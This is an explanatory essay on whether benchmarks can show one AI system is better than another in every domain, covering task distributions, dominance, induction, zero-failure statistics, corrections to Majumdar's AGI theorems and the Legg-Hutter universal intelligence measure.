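# Can a benchmark show that one AI system is better than another at everything?

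## What it means to say that one AI system is better at everything

A benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or small research projects. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work, but a few cover many. The names of some of these broader benchmarks, or the claims made for them, suggest that they are the last test of their kind or that they will show when a machine has become more capable than people. A system that takes first place on such a test may be said to beat its rivals, or people, at everything. That claim can mean several things, and evidence that is good enough for one meaning may offer little support for another.

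### What goes into a score

Benchmarking is older than modern AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the buying of computers. The Auerbach Corporation's 1962 reports compared machines on a few prototype jobs, so buyers didn't have to weigh every feature of every model on the market. Buyers only needed to know which machine would do their own office's work best.

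Raji and colleagues define a machine learning benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a common basis for comparing methods. The dataset specifies the task, such as labelling photographs. The metric summarizes a system's successes and failures in a single number, its score.

A domain is a kind of work or problem, such as law or chess, from which a test's makers can draw tasks. There is no official list of domains. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, tests scientific research and divides it into eleven domains. Materials science is separate from physics and chemistry, while medicine and biostatistics form a single domain. Another team could merge or split these domains without being wrong.

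A benchmark's makers also decide, openly or not, how often each task appears (the task distribution). Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions on more than a hundred subjects, but 41% of them are in mathematics, as Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). A system that is unusually good at mathematics therefore has an advantage it would not have if every subject had an equal share. ASI-Bench is also uneven, but less so. Its overall score is an average over 60 tasks in eleven domains, and since 60 is not divisible by eleven, some domains must count for more than others.

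A system's score also depends on the scoring rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of game-like puzzles that a system must work out without instructions. The score for each level is the number of moves a human player took divided by the number the system took, squared. A system that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. Without the squaring, it would get 10% for the same play.

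Finally, a benchmark tests a model together with its harness, meaning the software around it during the test (its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts). In one puzzle of the ARC-AGI-3 collection, the ARC Prize Foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on other puzzles. In a second puzzle it scored 0.0% either way. Settings can also change a score. When Zhou and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from "xhigh" to "ultra", its score on research tasks without guidance on method rose from 40.86 to 51.60. A claim that one model beats another is therefore also a claim about their harnesses and settings.

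### Superintelligence as a claim about domains

The most ambitious comparison is with the whole range of human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, in slightly different words. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. In 2009, writing for Edge, a website of essays by scientists and philosophers, he used the phrase "every significant cognitive domain". The usual definition now comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

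All three require a system to do much better than people in virtually every domain of interest, so great strength in some domains can't make up for weakness in others. Bostrom applied this reasoning to companies and the scientific community, which can do many things that no single person can. He did not count them as superintelligences, both because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

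The hedges in these definitions ("practically", "significant", "virtually", "of interest") are sensible. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can be better at it than a careful adult, but that is no reason to deny that a machine is superintelligent. Still, someone has to decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions are too many. Anyone who offers a benchmark as a test for superintelligence has made that decision by choosing the tasks.

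A claim that one AI system is better than another at everything has the same form, except that the margin need not be large and the comparison is with a machine. Deciding which domains to include is just as hard, even though these differences make the claim look easier to establish.

### Four readings of "better across all domains"

Suppose that two systems, A and B, have taken tests in four domains, each marked out of 100.

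| System | Law | Chess | Chemistry | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 |

Someone who looks at these figures and says that A is better than B across all domains might mean any of the following:

- A has the higher average. This is true, by 70 to 65.
- A leads in most domains. This is also true: it leads in three of the four.
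- A leads in every domain on a finite list, here the four in the table. This is false, because B is better at translation.
- A leads in every possible domain, including those that nobody has tested. This is false for the same reason, since translation is one of the possible domains.

If A leads B in every possible domain, it also leads in every domain on any list. If A leads in every domain on a list, it also has a higher average over that list and leads in a majority of its domains. None of these inferences works in reverse. Nor does a higher average guarantee a lead in most domains, or a lead in most domains a higher average. If A's score in translation fell from 40 to 10, A would still lead in three of the four domains, but its average would drop to 62.5, below B's.

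Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the task distribution. The averages of 70 and 65 give each domain a quarter of the weight. If translation had 40% of the weight and the other three domains shared the rest equally, both systems would average exactly 64. With any larger share for translation, B would come first, even though both systems' scores in each domain were unchanged. A 40% share for one domain is plausible, since mathematics has about that share of Humanity's Last Exam.

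Dominance avoids this problem. A dominates B if A scores at least as high as B in every domain and higher in at least one. Ties are allowed, so a tie at noughts and crosses doesn't prevent dominance. In the table, neither system dominates the other, so dominance doesn't rank them. If A's translation score rose from 40 to 60, A would dominate B on these four domains, and no choice of weights could put B ahead.

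Even then, A would dominate B only on those four tests. B might score higher on a fifth, in nursing or carpentry. Dominance over a list of tests and dominance over all domains have the same definition applied to different sets, and much confusion comes from reporting the first as if it were the second.

Published results can fall into the same pattern as the invented table. Zhou and colleagues gave 18 combinations of model and harness the same research tasks under four conditions, taking away guidance step by step. The two with the best overall scores were these:

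| Guidance given | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| Method only | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| Goal and data only | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| Goal and data, with distractions added | 50.41 | 42.39 |
| Overall | 55.84 | 50.29 |

These rows are conditions, not domains, so they have no direct bearing on generality. GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher average and leads in three of the four rows, but it does not dominate, because it scores about half a point lower in the row for full guidance. It is hard to say whether it really trails there. Its own results in that row had a standard deviation of 0.46 points over three runs, and Claude Opus 5 was run only once, so we can't tell how much its score would change on a second run. One doubtful comparison need not change which system has the higher average, but a claim of dominance has to hold in every row, so it is only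 as certain as the least certain one. Adding more domains makes the claim more likely to fail.

### Bounded and universal claims

These figures support a narrower claim about which system did better on specific tasks, under specific conditions, at a specific date. For example, in results published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol at its ultra setting, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged about five and a half points more than Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, on 60 research tasks without access to external tools. Another laboratory could check this claim by repeating the test, and it will remain true after better systems have replaced these two.

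A universal claim, the last of the four readings above, is that one system beats another in every domain, including untested ones. People seldom say this outright. More often, writers imply it by leaving out details as a result passes from a paper to an announcement to a headline. They drop first the harness, then the date, then the list of tasks, until "higher on these 60 tasks" has become "more intelligent".

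A comparison with people must also specify which people. Bostrom's 1998 definition refers to the best human brains. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each puzzle. It ranked those who finished a given level by how few moves they needed, and used the player at the middle, or just below it, as the human baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third best. This is a reasonable choice for testing whether machines can pick up new tasks as readily as ordinary people. But a system could earn a perfect score by playing as efficiently as a typical member of the public who finishes the puzzles, which is far from surpassing the best human minds in practically every field.

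### Tests with large names

*Humanity's Last Exam*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, has the boldest title. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", which limits the claim to academic questions with known, checkable answers. They also say that the exam is "far from the last benchmark for AI" and warn that high accuracy would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously. Riemer and Peter, the University of Sydney writers, object to commentators who see a path to superintelligence in tests like this one, an objection that Phan, Gatti and colleagues had already largely conceded.

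The ARC tests come with a different kind of claim. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, described ARC-AGI-3 before its release as the "most valuable and scientifically useful benchmark pointing toward AGI". The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The word "any" makes this a universal definition, much like Bostrom's, so it calls for the strongest of the four readings. But a system beats the test by matching human efficiency *averaged* over a set of private puzzles, which is the weakest sort of reading. The foundation seems aware of this mismatch, since it calls the gap between machines and people a moving target that will need new versions of the test. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* dropped some of this caution by presenting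 the test as a warning device.

Zhou and colleagues offer ASI-Bench as a way to track "capabilities that may define the dawn of artificial superintelligence". They also argue, more cautiously than the benchmark's name suggests, that gains on it are stronger evidence of progress in general intelligence than gains on conventional tests. Its eleven domains run from mathematics to robotics, and all of them belong to science, medicine or engineering. Of the three abilities that Bostrom singled out in 1998, the tasks bear on scientific creativity, but they do not test social skills, and it is hard to see how they could test general wisdom. A system could therefore score 100 on every task without being tested on most of Bostrom's definition.

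A universal definition of intelligence can also come without a test. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, and suggests that the long debate over how intelligent AI agents are "can finally come to an end". The definition is universal because it is meant to apply to any agent, human or artificial, but this does not mean that one agent will be better than another in every domain. One agent may predict the weather better and another the behaviour of a jury, and the definition alone is not enough to determine which is ahead. Chen also adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that such definitions are more or less satisfactory, never simply right or wrong, which is in tension with the hope of ending the debate.

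Raji and colleagues compare such projects to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but is finite. The comparison is mostly fair, but it does not settle the matter, because a finite sample can sometimes support a conclusion about what lies outside it, as in polling.

### The evidence and the questions to put to it

Mathematical argument can establish what a finite set of results implies about untested domains, and whether a measure defined over every possible environment avoids the difficulty. Re-analysis of published scores can help answer a narrower question, which is whether another defensible rule for combining many scores into one ranking would have put a different system first. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately change the tasks or the opponent to see whether the leading system keeps its lead. The historical record can show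 what happened, after systems began to score well, to earlier tests that people had presented as final.

The strongest case for general conclusions rests on the correlation between scores in different domains. If systems that do well in one domain nearly always do well in the others, then results from a modest number of domains help predict results in the rest. Researchers would still need to find out how accurate those predictions are and in which domains they fail. A high score on a test named after general ability may also reflect something narrower that was easier to mark, and reviews of what tests measure provide evidence on whether it does.

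## What a finite number of tests can prove

Suppose system A has beaten system B in every domain where anyone has compared them. This does not prove that A is better at everything, because B could still win in an untested domain, and one such win would make the claim false. Another win for A would still leave other domains untested.

### Wins, losses and the problem of induction

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that any argument from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases are similar. Logic alone can't establish this assumption, since a pattern can break without contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because arguing that it will keep working since it has worked so far relies on the same assumption. Karl Popper accepted this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He pointed out that observations can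 contradict a universal statement, such as "A is better than B at everything", but can't prove one, so scientists should look for the tests that a theory seems most likely to fail. Following this advice with AI systems would mean comparing A and B in the domains where A looked weakest. Benchmark makers more often choose domains where they can find questions with checkable answers.

A single low score doesn't always refute the claim that A is better at everything, because A may score below B by chance. Someone defending the claim can also reply that the domain is not "of interest", a phrase from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. That definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so one loss doesn't contradict it. The claim that A leads in virtually all domains is about a proportion, and a random sample of domains can support it.

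Nelson Goodman raised another problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

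A similar claim about AI would be that A beats B in every domain that has a public benchmark, and B beats A in all the others. All the published results fit this claim as well as they fit the claim that A beats B everywhere. We have no reason to think that the date affects the colour of emeralds, but having a public benchmark might affect which system is better in a domain, because developers can tune their systems to the benchmark or train them on its questions. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a high score indicates wider ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concept that the benchmark's makers had in mind. He cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Such a classifier would appear to recognise cows reliably if most of the test images showed pastures.

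Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that no set of benchmarks is enough to demonstrate generality. He says that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if a system were generally intelligent it would pass; it passed; therefore it is generally intelligent). He is right about the deductive logic, but most empirical science reasons from effects to probable causes, and a passed test can make a general ability more probable without proving it. How much more probable depends on how else the system could have passed. For the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, Roitblat describes how human workers could label a vast number of grids with their rules, so that the machine would only have to report the labels. The better testers can rule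 out such methods, the more a high score should count as evidence of a general ability.

### Proofs that cover every case

One of the two ways to prove a claim about every case is to test them all. A firm that needs a system for only four kinds of paperwork can try systems A and B on all four, leaving no domain untested. It would still be judging each kind of paperwork from a sample of documents.

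The other way is to reason from the structure of the problem. A well-known puzzle, which Roitblat uses for a different purpose, shows how this works. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, of which there are over 12 million for the full board alone, but this would answer the question for only one size of board. However, each domino covers one red square and one black square, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining squares. This argument works for every board with an even number of squares along each side, including sizes nobody has tried.

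*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) did something similar for a competitive game. The researchers' program, Chinook, had played the world champion Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their 1992 match. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later, leaving it unclear who was better. More matches could not have settled the question, but a proof that Chinook could avoid losing to anyone would do much to settle it.

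The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the correct result (win, loss or draw) for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions they had already solved. A player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the search could ignore the other replies. For a similar reason, the team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. The forward search took about 10^14 steps and produced a strategy that gets at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour.

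This is a claim about every possible opponent, including future ones, and no match record could support it. But Schaeffer and colleagues call the game only "weakly solved", meaning that they have a strategy from the starting position but not from every position that could arise. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to take advantage of it. A program that relied on the proof alone would never lose, but it might draw with a beginner whom a different program would beat, and so finish below that program in a tournament.

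Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game against a capable player in 1963. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, people exaggerated the result over time, until some claimed that checkers was already solved.

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computational proof that perfect play in Othello, a game with around 10^28 positions, also ends in a draw. Chess, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, remains unsolved. Size is only part of the obstacle, because all these proofs depend on rules that specify every legal move and every final result. There are no such rules for a contract negotiation or a hospital ward, so nobody could prove in this way that one system is better at everything.

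### What a clean record can rule out

Without a proof, random sampling can still limit how often A loses. Suppose that A and B attempt n tasks, which a tester has drawn independently and at random from a large pool, and that A never does worse than B. Let p be the share of the whole pool on which A would lose. The chance that A gets through one random task without losing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through all n is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a clean record very surprising. The usual 95% upper limit is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

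(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit after n tasks with no losses is close to 3/n. For 300 tasks, that is about 1%. The limit falls as n grows but never reaches zero.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember 3/n whenever they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet seen a disaster in their own practice. Engineers use the same reasoning to decide how many trial runs a component must survive. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that sorts cases into two classes. It also notes that developers may already have adjusted the system to pass, a complication that matters for AI.

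Tighter limits require many more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets out that under the exact formula it takes 29 clean trials to get the limit below 10%, 299 to get it below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. A clean record on a smaller test is weak evidence that losses are very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on a set of 313 prompts. Likewise, a system that loses one task in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of losing none on a set of 313 tasks.

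These limits also assume that the system loses no tasks. A single loss in 300 tasks raises the upper limit on its loss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and in a set of 300 tasks, a leading AI system usually fails far more than one that a rival can do.

The limit is not the probability that A is better at everything. Calculating that probability requires an estimate of how likely the claim was before the tests, and the answer can depend heavily on this estimate. One person might start by giving the claim a 50% chance and spreading the other 50% evenly over every loss rate from 0 to 100%. After 20 wins in 20 random draws, they should give the claim a probability of about 95%. Someone who started at 1% and spread the rest in the same way would reach only about 17%, and would need some 300 straight wins to reach 75%. Someone who spread all of their belief evenly over the possible loss rates would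 have given no weight to a rate of exactly zero, and no number of wins would change that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts openly build what they know into the starting probabilities, partly because different starting points meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice.

### Ten thousand questions from twenty domains

All of these calculations assume that the tests are drawn independently from the pool the claim is about. Most benchmarks don't meet this condition, and the resulting error can be very large.

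Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, 500 in each of 20 domains, and A has the higher score in all 20. For a claim about domains, n is the number of domains sampled, which is at most 20, because A's score on 500 law questions is little guide to how it would do in nursing. The upper limit on the share of domains where A loses is then 14%, compared with 0.03% if n were 10,000. A could lose in about one domain in seven and still have a 5% chance of winning all 20 in the sample. Raising the number of questions to 5,000 per domain would make each of the 20 wins more certain but leave the 14% limit unchanged.

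| Independent draws, all won | 95% upper limit on the share lost |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

ASI-Bench covers eleven scientific domains, and it would be in the top row even if one system won all eleven. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, but they are all academic.

Since there is no official list of domains, the makers of the imaginary benchmark could split each of their 20 domains into five and report 100 wins. The limit would fall from 14% to 3% without any new questions. The 3% figure would be wrong because the pieces are not independent. A system that leads in contract law will probably lead in property law too.

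Survey statisticians have a standard correction for related draws. If each domain supplies m questions, and the results on two questions from the same domain have a correlation of r, then N questions estimate an overall average about as precisely as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 500 questions per domain and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 questions are equivalent to about 196 independent ones. For estimating how many domains A would lose, however, the sample size is the number of domains, which is only 20.

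The 14% limit was calculated as if the 20 domains had been drawn at random, but benchmark makers don't choose domains that way. They have no complete list to draw from, and they have good practical reasons to choose domains where experts are available and answers are easy to mark. At best, then, the limit applies to domains that the same makers might have chosen in the same way. It doesn't apply to work that is hard to mark, such as calming a frightened patient or bringing up a child. This seems a more serious problem than the small number of domains, because adding more domains of the same kind would not solve it.

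A partial remedy is to sample from the work that people actually do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next sample will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. In one simulation, the researchers treated 4,961 sessions from a collection called SWE-Chat as the whole population. They drew 3,000 sessions at random, with replacement, calculating the limit at each step, and repeated this process 1,000 times. Because they had the whole population, they could compare the limit with the true chance.

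A related estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If a company drew 1,000 of its jobs at random, and 30 belonged to domains that appeared only once in the sample, then about 3% of its work would be in domains that the sample had missed. That would be useful to the company, but the estimate weights each domain by how often the work comes up, so rare domains hardly count. A claim that one system is better at everything has to hold in rare domains as well as common ones.

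### How to test for a lead in every named domain

A more modest claim is only that A is better than B in each of 20 named domains. Each domain needs its own test, because an average across all 20 can't show that A is better in every one.

The appropriate method is an intersection-union test. Its starting hypothesis is that, in at least one domain, A is not better. The tester runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level in each of the 20 domains, and declares A better in all of them only if every test succeeds. The tester does not need a stricter level to account for the number of tests. If A is not better at translation, for example, a false declaration would require the translation test to succeed wrongly, which has a chance of at most 5%, whatever happens in the other 19. A correction for multiple tests is needed for a different claim, that A is better in *at least one* domain. If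 the two systems were equal everywhere, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success 64% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule in trials with co-primary endpoints, where a drug has to succeed on each of several measures. In Alzheimer's trials, for example, regulators have often wanted to see a benefit in the patient's ability to manage daily life as well as in memory and thinking.

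The method often misses a real lead. Suppose that A is better in all 20 domains, and that each domain has enough questions to give its test a 90% chance of detecting A's lead (its power). If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 detect its lead is 0.9^20, or about 12%. To raise this overall chance to 90%, each test would need a power of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. The number of questions required is proportional to the square of the sum of two values from the normal distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power. That square rises from (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 8.6 to (1.645 + 2.559)² ≈ 17.7, so each domain needs roughly twice as many questions.

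Suppose that in every domain A is right and B is wrong on 17.5% of the questions, B is right and A is wrong on 12.5%, and on the rest they both succeed or both fail. A's true lead is then five percentage points. A 90% chance of detecting that lead in one domain requires about 1,020 questions. A 90% chance of detecting it in all 20 domains at once requires about 2,100 questions in each, or 42,000 in total. The imaginary benchmark with 500 questions per domain would have about a 66% chance of detecting the lead in any one domain, but only about a one in 4,400 chance of detecting it in all 20. A failed test of this kind is therefore very weak evidence that A does not lead everywhere.

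The 12% figure depends on the tests being independent. *R-BED* includes a standard inequality for two events whose relationship is unknown. The chance that both happen is at most the smaller of their separate chances, and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). Extended to 20 tests with 90% power each, the inequality allows an overall power anywhere from zero to 90%. Using separate sets of questions should make errors in different domains mostly independent, so 12% is probably a fair guide. A fault that affected a whole run, such as a badly configured harness, would make the errors less independent.

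Dominance allows ties, so a test for it could replace "better in every domain" with "no more than one point worse in any domain, and better in at least one". This test requires more questions wherever the two systems are close. If they were exactly equal in a domain, and disagreed on 30% of the questions as before, a 90% chance of ruling out a one-point deficit would require about 25,700 questions in that domain alone.

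### Majumdar's theorems on generality

The tests described so far start with a pool of tasks that someone has already chosen. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) tries to prove that no claim of general ability makes sense without that choice. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a set of tasks, a task distribution, a scoring method and a budget of resources such as computing time. A system counts as AGI relative to those four if it satisfies nine conditions.

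Most of Majumdar's proofs use only the condition he calls breadth, which requires the system to reach a certain score on all but a small, fixed share of tasks drawn from the distribution. For example, the system might have to score at least 70 out of 100 on at least 95% of tasks. The other conditions include learning from practice, robustness to small changes in the tasks and sound judgement of its own chances of success. Majumdar also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over every possible problem, but the proofs discussed here don't depend on them.

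His central theorem is that a system can qualify under one task distribution and fail under another. To prove it, he puts all the weight on a task that the system does well, and then all the weight on one that it does badly. The proof has a gap, because doing well on one task doesn't guarantee that the system meets the other eight conditions. The gap is easy to close by starting with a system that already qualifies under some distribution but scores below the threshold on at least one task. Moving all the weight to that task makes the system fail. Changing the weights also reversed the order of the two systems in the invented table of scores.

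Majumdar also argues that even an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can make a system fail (Theorem 6.2), but his proof doesn't support this. The proof adds weight to a task that the system fails, and it works only if the added weight is larger than the allowance. Suppose that the allowance is 5% and the system currently fails 2% of tasks. The system then loses its breadth only if more than three percentage points of weight move from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. Only a system exactly at its limit is as fragile as Majumdar suggests. His condition on how a system judges its own chances may be easier to break, though he doesn't argue this. It applies separately to each level of stated confidence, so a few extra failures could break it at a level that the system rarely uses.

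His theorem on robustness (Theorem 6.5) contains a similar slip. As printed, it implies that a system is not robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes its performance noticeably worse on any share of them, however small. But the definition of robustness allows performance to worsen on a set share of tasks, and the last step of the proof is valid only when that share is zero. If the definition allows 5%, a change that harms performance on 1% of tasks does not disqualify the system. The theorem becomes correct, though much less striking, if performance has to worsen on a larger share of tasks than the definition allows.

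Majumdar's theorem about averages holds up better. He shows that, over a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any choice of weights equals its score on its worst task (Theorem 6.4). A system that scores above 70 on every task therefore has an average above 70 under every set of weights, although Majumdar doesn't pursue this and concludes that no standard of general ability based on averages can be independent of the distribution. Likewise, A has a higher average than B under every set of weights if, and only if, it scores higher on every task. Few pairs of systems will meet that standard, which is one reason people combine scores into rankings and run into other problems, such as Arrow's theorem on voting.

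Majumdar's Theorem 6.3 limits the expected gap between a system's average on n practice tasks and its average over the whole distribution. The limit is the square root of 2I/n, where I measures how much information about the practice tasks the system has retained. With 300 tasks and I equal to 1, the limit is about eight percentage points. Once I reaches half of n, the limit is 100 points and therefore useless, as one would expect if a system had memorised the answers. Majumdar misreads his formula when he writes that good practice results can't reliably show good general performance if I is small, because a small I lowers the limit on the gap. More seriously, a supporting lemma in his appendix, taken literally, implies that practice could never improve performance on new tasks drawn independently. Such improvement is one of the nine conditions, so no system could qualify.

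The other result about evidence (Theorem 6.6) is that an evaluator with a finite record of tests cannot keep the chance of misjudging whether a system qualifies below 50% for every possible distribution. To prove this, Majumdar compares a distribution under which the system qualifies with one that contains more failures than the allowance. These are often easy to tell apart. For example, if the system never fails under the first distribution and fails at least 5% of tasks under the second, the chance that 300 draws from the second include no failures is at most about one in five million. A better proof would compare a failure rate of exactly 5% with one a tiny fraction higher, since no practical number of tests can separate those.

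This is a real limit, but it affects any measurement with a sharp cut-off, and the usual remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose that evaluators want to pass systems that fail at most 1% of tasks and reject those that fail at least 5%, and would accept either verdict for systems in between. They can draw 190 tasks at random and pass any system with four or fewer failures. The chance of a wrong verdict is then below 5% for any system in either group. They still have to draw the tasks from the right distribution, which is harder.

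Majumdar's last major claim is that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether it qualifies as AGI (Theorem 7.1). He relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general method for deciding from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty arises because no general method can identify which programs will run forever.

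But the systems in Majumdar's paper have limited budgets, so a tester can settle the question on a finite list of tasks by running each system and stopping it when its time is up. A tester can observe that a system has run out of time, but not that a program will run forever. Majumdar's appendix makes the theorem seem to apply by treating a system that exceeds its budget as a computation that never ends.

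Part of the claim still holds when there are infinitely many tasks. A system could be designed to fail task number n if some other program stops within n steps, and to pass it otherwise. This system always finishes on time, but it passes every task only if the other program never stops, which no general method can determine. So no general method can decide whether a system succeeds on *every* task in an infinite collection. Breadth is easier to check because it allows some failures. If the tester can calculate the task distribution, running the tasks that carry nearly all the weight is enough to decide every case that isn't too close to the threshold.

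The lack of a general method also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system, as the checkers program shows. So Majumdar goes too far in inferring that a system could never certify its own generality.

With these corrections, Majumdar's main point still stands for any claim based on an average or a pass rate. Such a claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, the scoring rule and the budget. Majumdar concludes that strong claims of AGI without these details are undefined rather than false. That conclusion doesn't fit the claim that one system beats another at everything, because this claim doesn't depend on weights. Once people agree on how to score the two systems and what resources to allow them, a single established loss makes it false.

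## Measures that cover every possible environment

A measure could avoid the choice of tasks that Majumdar calls for by including every task. In 2007, two researchers defined a measure of intelligence that covers every environment a computer could simulate and weights each by a fixed rule. If the rule were neutral, the measure could show that one system is better than another in general, without anyone having to choose the domains.

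### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then defined this ability mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, but if they are biased, an agent that notices can do better. Legg and Hutter think any game, problem or test seems to fit this form.

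The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms have these meanings:

- E contains every environment that a program can simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
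- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A long random string has no program much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

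The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

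*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe, whereas the weights determine how much each environment counts towards a score. A hospital ward would take a very long program to describe, but that doesn't justify giving success there almost no weight.

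Like any weighted average, the measure can rank one agent above another that does better in some environments. Legg and Hutter, for example, compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. The simple agent has the higher universal intelligence because it can learn a little in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. This seems right as a judgement of breadth. But Deep Blue would still win at chess, so even a perfect measurement of universal intelligence would not show that one system is better at everything.

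### Why the score depends on a choice of computer

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. Finding a 500-bit program proves that an environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. Proving that it is exactly 500 would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition that practical tests can only approximate by sampling environments.

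A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by no more than the length of that program. This difference is negligible for many purposes, but in the Legg-Hutter measure each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

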